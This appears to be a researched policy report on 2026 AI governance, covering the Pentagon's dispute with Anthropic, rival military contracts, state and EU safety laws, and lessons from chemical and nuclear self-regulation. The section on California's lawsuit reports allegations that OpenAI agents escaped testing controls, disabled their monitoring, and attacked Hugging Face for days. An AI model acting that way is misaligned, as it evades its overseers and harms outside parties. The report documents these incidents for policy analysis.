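| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
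| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the sanctions | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: sanctions unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, the government based its whole rationale on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government later stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future version. The district court found no sign that the company planned to do so, and the judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while both limits were in force. In April 2026,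 news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the other designation. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. It held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

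Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but other agencies may use it.

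### What the rivals signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the sanctions. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists both of Anthropic's limits as OpenAI's own "red lines", adds a third against high-stakes automated decisions, and says that several other developers generally share them.

Google followed in late April. It says it has the same two red lines, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A year earlier, Google had removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) reports that xAI also accepted "all lawful use", and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did so on similar terms. The article mentions no comparable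 red lines in xAI's deal.

The table compares Anthropic's terms with the parts of OpenAI's contract that the company has published and with press reports of Google's. Reuters could not verify the reported Google terms on filters and vetoes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, as amended on 2 March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
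| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Same wording as for surveillance, and covers target selection |
| Technical safeguards | The model's training; no power to monitor or block its use | OpenAI runs and updates its own filters on a cloud service | Google must help adjust its filters at the government's request |
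| Who can act on a breach | Anthropic could object, but could not see the use | OpenAI can check for breaches and end the contract | Google has no veto over lawful operations |

### The same words for different limits

The companies disagreed mainly about what the law already forbids. When Altman announced OpenAI's deal, he said the Pentagon agreed with the two principles and "reflects them in law and policy", as quoted in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. OpenAI explained that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, so permission for lawful uses would not cover it. But legal experts told Nolan that officials may buy data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Amodei had objected to this practice.

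OpenAI's first contract did not clearly prevent surveillance of Americans using purchased data, because it ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information and tied that limit to existing law. The amendment three days later expressly covered purchased data. It also dropped the word "mass", which makes OpenAI's limit broader than Anthropic's in that respect. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

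OpenAI's amended text comes close to Anthropic's limit in substance. The main remaining gap comes from the word "intentionally". Anthropic had warned the Pentagon that AI might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and the amended text does not cover that.

The two companies are further apart on weapons. OpenAI's clause applies only where existing rules require human control, so it adds little to those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, which would protect the limit if a later administration loosened them. However, the published extract gives a date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, not for the phrase about human control.

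OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. That is an obstacle for drones that must work without a connection. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a networked weapon, so the limit also depends on OpenAI's filters and staff.

Those filters are the best part of OpenAI's case. Anthropic's wording was stricter, but the company had no way of knowing whether the Pentagon followed it. OpenAI can watch for forbidden uses, has cleared staff working with the Pentagon, and says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. If these measures work as described, a weaker clause could protect Americans better than a stronger one that nobody can check. Outsiders cannot confirm that they do, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and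 that other clauses might undermine the assurances.

These terms also make the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic harder to understand. Michael had cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails" as a danger, yet the Pentagon let OpenAI run and update its own guardrails. The Pentagon apparently accepted a supplier's technical control if the supplier agreed that the law, not the company, set the limits on military use.

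Google's terms are the weakest of the three. Experts told Nolan that phrases such as "should not be used for" do not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. On one reading, the Pentagon could conduct mass surveillance as long as a human oversaw it. Bullock reads the terms as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that blocks something lawful. But Google dropped out of a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, The Next Web reports, so it may be more selective about projects than its contract requires.

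Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on surveillance were therefore largely the same in substance, but their limits on weapons were only partly the same. Google's limits on both matched theirs mostly in wording. This resembles the surveys in which voters agreed on a principle but disagreed about how to apply it.

### Support from rivals' staff

Many people at rival companies sided with Anthropic. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned in a brief that the sanctions would chill professional debate about AI's risks. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in Washington, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

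Protest had more effect at OpenAI than at Google. After OpenAI's deal, staff objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of it. At Google, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, later rising to about a thousand. A staff revolt in 2018 had led Google to give up Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, but this time management told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

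A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists where they had organised. In 2026, Google's lawyers and managers could also use what had happened to Anthropic as a new argument.

### Should a supplier decide?

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and if every supplier forbade different uses, officers would have to plan around all of those limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

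As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, the worry about a private veto was reasonable, although the district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its two limits. Amodei also agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

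The democratic argument is weaker where legislators have not made a decision. Congress had stalled on military AI when Google signed, so "lawful" partly meant that nobody had yet written a rule. The argument also supports buying from another company, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, more than it supports punishing Anthropic. The appeals court did accept a reason for also keeping Claude out of contractors' work on Pentagon systems, since checking every use would have been slow and costly. But that reason does not justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

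### Was the refusal a sales opportunity?

Critics of OpenAI say that it took advantage of a rival's stand. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

OpenAI replies that it was trying to calm the dispute, and that it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to resolve things with Anthropic. Its opposition to the supply chain label supports this account, because the label would have helped its sales.

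OpenAI's timing is harder to defend. It signed first and added wording to close the gap on purchased data only after the backlash. It could have asked for that wording before signing, when the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and badly wanted another. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same limits that week, the threat would have been weaker, though xAI would still have been available.

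Instead, Anthropic was like the company that waits alone in the two-company games. Each new contract made it harder for the next developer to refuse. By late April, Google could argue that its main rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks.

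## What changes when governments enforce the promises?

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer to loosen two of the developers' limits. Several American states and the EU have instead used the law to hold developers to their own safety frameworks.

### From promise to duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties fall on frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

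Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it approaches ten matters, such as setting thresholds, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased weights and managing the risks of internal use. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in one incident. It does not set the thresholds or prescribe the safeguards that must follow.

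SB 53 is firmer about safety reports. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Under this rule, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 22 days late. If training GPT-4.1 took enough computing power for the law to apply, OpenAI also could not have justified releasing it without a safety report by saying that it had better models.

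The definition of "deploy" leaves some room for argument, because it excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. That exception makes sense for testers, but a company might try to apply it to a public "experiment". A court would probably doubt that Halden gave two million subscribers its model mainly so that they could evaluate it.

Companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They may not punish staff who handle safety incidents for reporting suspected violations to the attorney general. This protection could matter a great deal, since outsiders rarely learn that a company has cut its testing short.

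New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and launch reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules. Davis Polk adds that the state attorney general will enforce some of the duties. The penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

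Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Those that sign can use the code to show that they comply, and the others must show it some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company may develop or sell a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the promise in the Seoul text and has the same weakness, since the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk. But the company must give its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, so an official at least sees the reasoning.

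| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Closely aligned with California | Over 10^25 operations, as a presumption |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new text and reasons within 30 days | Same framework duties; the new office can add rules | Keep a log of changes; send updates to the AI Office within five working days |
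| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | New office and attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

### Obeying a rule you can rewrite

If Halden sold its model on day twelve while its framework still required thirty days of testing, California could fine it. If Halden called the launch a research preview, the attorney general could ask a court to decide what "release" means instead of leaving that to Halden's lawyers.

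But Halden would probably be legally safe if it changed "thirty" to "ten" on day eleven. Under SB 53, it could start selling the next day and wait until day 41 to publish the new rule and its reasons. Nobody has to approve the change or find the reasons convincing. A prosecutor might argue that the old rule binds the company until the new one is public, though the law is not explicit about this.

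The duty to publish reasons is still an improvement. Under SB 53, xAI would have had to publish its reasons for dropping the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. California could have fined the company if that explanation was materially misleading, unless xAI had given it reasonably and in good faith.

A company can also limit its legal exposure by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. So in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop from the Responsible Scaling Policy, it was changing a document that it did not treat as its legal framework.

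Any careful lawyer might have advised the same, because once a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, every specific promise in the framework is a legal risk, and ambitious plans are safer outside it. The law therefore gives developers a reason to make their binding promises vague. Anthropic's position may be open to challenge, however, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a prosecutor could argue the scaling policy counts too.

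Gallagher cites Dean Ball's view that the lack of prescribed content is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to write good standards. The developers' early mistakes support this view. But a law can leave the content to companies and still control when a change takes effect. If SB 53 required thirty days' notice before a company could rely on a looser rule, Halden's revision would not apply until day 41, and by then Halden could have finished the original thirty days of testing.

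### The first allegation

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. The dispute was now about the law as well as a voluntary promise.

Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) quotes OpenAI as "confident in our compliance". The company considers the safeguards necessary only when a model has long-range autonomy. It said that indirect tests had shown no such ability and that its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field at completing tasks autonomously, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

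SB 53 excuses a company's false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court found the wording clear, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading might protect its statements but not the release.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the claim remains an allegation. Even a finding against OpenAI would cost it little directly, since the maximum penalty for one violation is about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a developer had broken its own safety rules could do more damage than the penalty, especially to a company preparing to sell shares.

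### California sues over Hugging Face

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices and can also apply to conduct that breaks other laws. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that harms or endangers the community at large.

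The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Bonta, OpenAI removes safeguards from its experimental models and had assured the public that it tested them under strict control, but then missed signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Bonta also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

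The older laws are probably attractive partly because SB 53 fits this incident badly. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the hack seems to have fallen far short of that. Otherwise, California would have to prove that the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be harder than proving that the attack happened.

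A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would close this gap. The text published by Rep. Trahan's office counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A deception claim depends on what a company told the public at the time, so OpenAI could not escape it by revising its framework afterwards. But neither law specifies in advance how secure a developer's test environment has to be, so a court would have to decide that after the harm.

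OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

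OpenAI's point about its rivals has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but it does not rebut the charge of deception. OpenAI could have described the problem misleadingly even if the whole industry shares it, though California has not yet proved that it did.

The suit may also affect how open developers are. Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports as evidence, including its disclosure that agents had disabled their monitoring. A company that published nothing would have given California less to quote. But withholding information also carries legal risks. Bonta attacks OpenAI for doing so, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states pressing the company for answers.

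### Washington intervenes without a licensing law

The federal government has no general system for approving models before release, but it intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the first intervention involved Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials feared that the models would help people carry out cyberattacks.

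Axios calls this "improvised regulation" and mentions no refusal by either company. It was a sharp change for the administration, which had publicly resisted anything like a drug regulator for AI. In March the White House had recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the duties it places on developers without replacing them.

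Other federal involvement that year, such as OpenAI's notice to the administration about its August slowdown and the White House accord of September, was voluntary. A signatory that ignored the accord would break its promise, but that alone would not be illegal.

Officials who improvise can act on a model before customers get it, which SB 53 cannot guarantee. But outsiders can't check these decisions against a published rule. A developer doesn't know beforehand which model will alarm officials, and the public can't tell whether officials lifted a restriction because the danger had passed or because the company had lobbied them. The government's interest in limiting models also varies. In February one part of the administration was punishing Anthropic for keeping limits on its models, and by summer officials were imposing limits of their own.

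### What the developers ask for

By July the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for regulation. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release and an American-led body to have the power to limit access to the most dangerous ones. They disagreed about who should have the final say.

| | Modelled on | Who would decide | How it would work |
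|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | The US aviation regulator | A federal agency | It could block a release from its first day |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The body that polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews at first, which could become a condition of sale |
| Altman (OpenAI) | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Countries and companies would need certification to get access to models and markets |

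Amodei's plan would bind developers soonest. Hassabis's could start without waiting for Congress, but its review is voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could decline it. Altman's is the only one designed to include other countries, which a purely American rule would leave out, but many governments would have to agree to it first.

Amodei's November proposals would cover training and internal use as well as releases. Besides the wait of 60 to 90 days, they would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block training it considered too risky. For internal use, SB 53 requires only assessments and reports. The proposals would also fix the main weakness of the state laws, because a company could not shorten the wait by editing its own framework.

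OpenAI's two principles from November did not name a regulator, but the company has been more specific in California. In August, a year after lobbying against SB 53, it asked the state to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to make companies monitor models for incidents such as break-ins during training and testing, and meet stricter security requirements throughout development.

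The legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. They did not want the agreement to replace regulation. Nine days later Amodei proposed something similar.

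### Do large companies want rules that hurt small ones?

The usual version of Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about cost. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's additions to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established developers if the law were extended to more companies. Newer companies would have to pay for safety staff, monitoring technology and review committees, which would also slow development.

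OpenAI made the same argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote to Newsom, which makes the point hard for it to dismiss now. Kimura also accepts that the safeguards may be necessary, but thinks they can still give OpenAI an advantage.

SB 53 as enacted is poor evidence that regulation protects large AI developers from smaller competitors. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue does not need a safety framework, even if it trains a frontier model. It must still report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each model, none of which should cost much. Legislators originally set the revenue limit at $100 million and, according to a California Assembly analysis, raised it to answer opponents' concerns.

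The same analysis points to a different kind of influence, toward weaker rules. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The resulting law mostly requires what the leading developers were already doing, and its preamble describes published frameworks as an industry best practice. Companies can benefit from weak rules for everyone as well as from strict rules for their rivals, and in California weak rules seem the more realistic worry.

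Supporters of common rules reply that only the law can stop a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. In the first two-company game, Halden gets 5 from releasing while its rival waits and 3 from waiting too, so an expected penalty of more than 2 would make waiting the better choice. Waiting would still be better if the rival released. If the state caught only one breach in four, the fine itself would have to exceed 8. In the assurance game, an expected penalty of just over 1 would be enough.

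SB 53's fines are nowhere near that size. By the rough estimate used earlier, launching new models a month late could have cost Anthropic about $2 billion in a quarter. To fine the company that much, California would have to prove some 2,000 violations at the maximum penalty. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of annual revenue, would also be about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The argument for common rules is sound, but it supports laws with large penalties or a power to block releases, not the American state laws as they stand.

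Regulatory capture is a more serious risk in some of the new proposals than in others. Certification has fixed costs, which are hardest on small companies and on developers that publish their weights. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it. The largest funders of an industry-funded body could also end up writing its tests. A waiting period after training a much more capable model is harder to explain as a way to protect leading companies from competition, because it would delay them first and give the others time to catch up.

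OpenAI's request in California is harder to classify. It had already paid for stronger monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so it would gain if rivals had to pay too, whether its motive was safety or competitive advantage. OpenAI could make competitive advantage a less plausible motive by asking the state to keep the $500 million limit and raise the $1 million cap on penalties. It would then face larger penalties for its own mistakes, while most start-ups would be no worse off.

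## Which industry promises held in other fields?

AI developers' record on safety promises covers only a few years. Chemical companies and nuclear utilities have policed themselves for decades. The chemical companies had almost no enforcement at first, while the utilities have had a great deal. Researchers have measured the chemical companies' results in detail. The evidence on nuclear power is less precise but more encouraging.

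### A promise without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

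The codes resembled AI safety frameworks. They required members to keep reducing waste and releases, but each company set its own target, chose how to reach it, and graded its own progress each year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

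King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

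The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Members also did worse in a separate test of how companies improved relative to their peers, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The safest conclusion is that membership did not help. The industry's total emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that owed little to its promise.

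Companies that join may have pollution that is harder to reduce, which would make the programme look worse than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this by looking at pressure on a company's other plants. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join, but its plant in Louisiana should not become cleaner or dirtier as a direct result. The method fails if Dow copies the New Jersey improvements in Louisiana. The final version of the study, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, estimates that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants, an increase equal to nearly four years of the average plant's progress in reducing pollution.

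The same pair found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69.3 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents, so its size is uncertain.

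Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion damages a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours who may never trace the source. If so, the companies kept the part of the promise that was in their own interest. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 fits this pattern, because the model would have harmed OpenAI's own customers first.

Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem. AI companies' joint pledges could likewise reassure the public without making any model safer.

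### What did outside auditors add?

The industry replied to its critics in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, using non-members' plants for comparison, and found that introducing third-party certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. An early draft (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) had found a reduction, but the published analysis did not. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found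 no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

The strongest evidence in the industry's favor comes from the American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, which reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. But its members may have been safer anyway, because they are larger or make different products. The studies of certification were designed to rule out such explanations.

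Certification may have failed because the original codes told companies which procedures to have, not how much to emit. If an auditor confirms only that a plant has a procedure for setting pollution targets, the plant can pass with an easy target. An AI developer could similarly pass an audit of whether it follows its safety framework, even if the framework permits almost anything.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar programme seems to have worked. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also sets no pollution limits. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash call it a "weak sword" because outside auditors check each facility, but nobody has to publish the results and the penalties are mild. Among more than 3,000 American facilities, they found that certified ones cut their emissions more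 than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past pollution and for which facilities chose to join.

Facilities chose individually to seek ISO certificates, while the chemical association imposed certification on all its members at once, including those that had joined for the logo. That may explain the different results, although plants that seek certificates may also be better run in ways the data do not capture. Together, the studies suggest that audits help companies more when they are willing to be audited.

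Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied American industrial facilities that had promised to look for their own violations of the Clean Air Act and report them. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of violations were less likely to do so. If the same is true of AI, another pledge is less likely to improve the conduct of a developer that has already broken its reporting promises.

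Self-policing can fail badly when the regulator withdraws. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other industries for lessons after the 2010 spill, gives two examples. In 2004 America's financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which it ended four years later after several banks had misjudged a fall in house prices. Environmental regulators accepted the electric utilities' voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

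### How nuclear utilities policed one another

Part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Their leaders had realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. As the institute's first chairman put it, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the institute as a surprisingly successful case of self-regulation.

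When the National Commission reported in 2011, the institute was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, watching how staff ran the plant and handled simulated emergencies. Utility employees could not inspect their own company's plants.

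The institute then graded each site from 1 to 5.

| Grade | Share of sites | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Public praise at an industry dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | No public announcement |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | For a 4, the chief executive had to explain the grade to the others on the spot |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

Once a year the institute's president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. The grades were not made public, which made it easier for plants to be frank with inspectors. But an executive with a bad plant had to explain it to the people best able to judge any excuses, all of whom would suffer if that plant had an accident. They could also lend staff to help fix the plant.

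A poor grade also cost a plant money, because the utilities' mutual insurer saw the grades and charged well-rated plants less. The insurer required each plant's owner to belong to the institute or prove it had equally good oversight, and no owner had ever left the institute. By law, reactor owners also share the cost of damage to the public from a serious accident at any plant, up to a limit. Synapse Energy Economics' *Financial Insecurity* put this shared cover at $9.3 billion in the early 2000s.

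Finally, the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. The two met four times a year, and the institute reported serious problems at particular plants.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how these pressures worked together. In December 1984 the institute's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*. Some operators were sleeping on the job. The institute put private pressure on the owner by sending letters and more inspectors, but the owner did not fix the problems. The NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987, more than two years after the inspectors' finding. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting, an industry panel convened by the institute condemned it, and several top executives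 lost their jobs.

### Did the institute make reactors safer?

The National Commission credits the institute with helping to reduce emergency shutdowns and to cut radiation accidents to about a sixth of their 1980s rate. But the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in the studies of Responsible Care. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience each year. The effect of the AI commitments is similarly hard to measure because nearly all the leading American developers signed them.

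Critics doubt both the institute and the regulator behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has said that the institute did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that its funding from the industry may be a conflict of interest. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements, across at least 62 plants, that utilities had still not made. It also quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was true, the threat from the regulator was weaker than Rees's account suggests, although Peach Bottom shows it was real.

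In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the plant to delay the shutdown needed to inspect the lid. An NRC task force blamed the plant, the nuclear industry and the NRC for not learning enough from earlier problems elsewhere. Spreading such lessons was one of the institute's main jobs, so Davis-Besse counts against it too.

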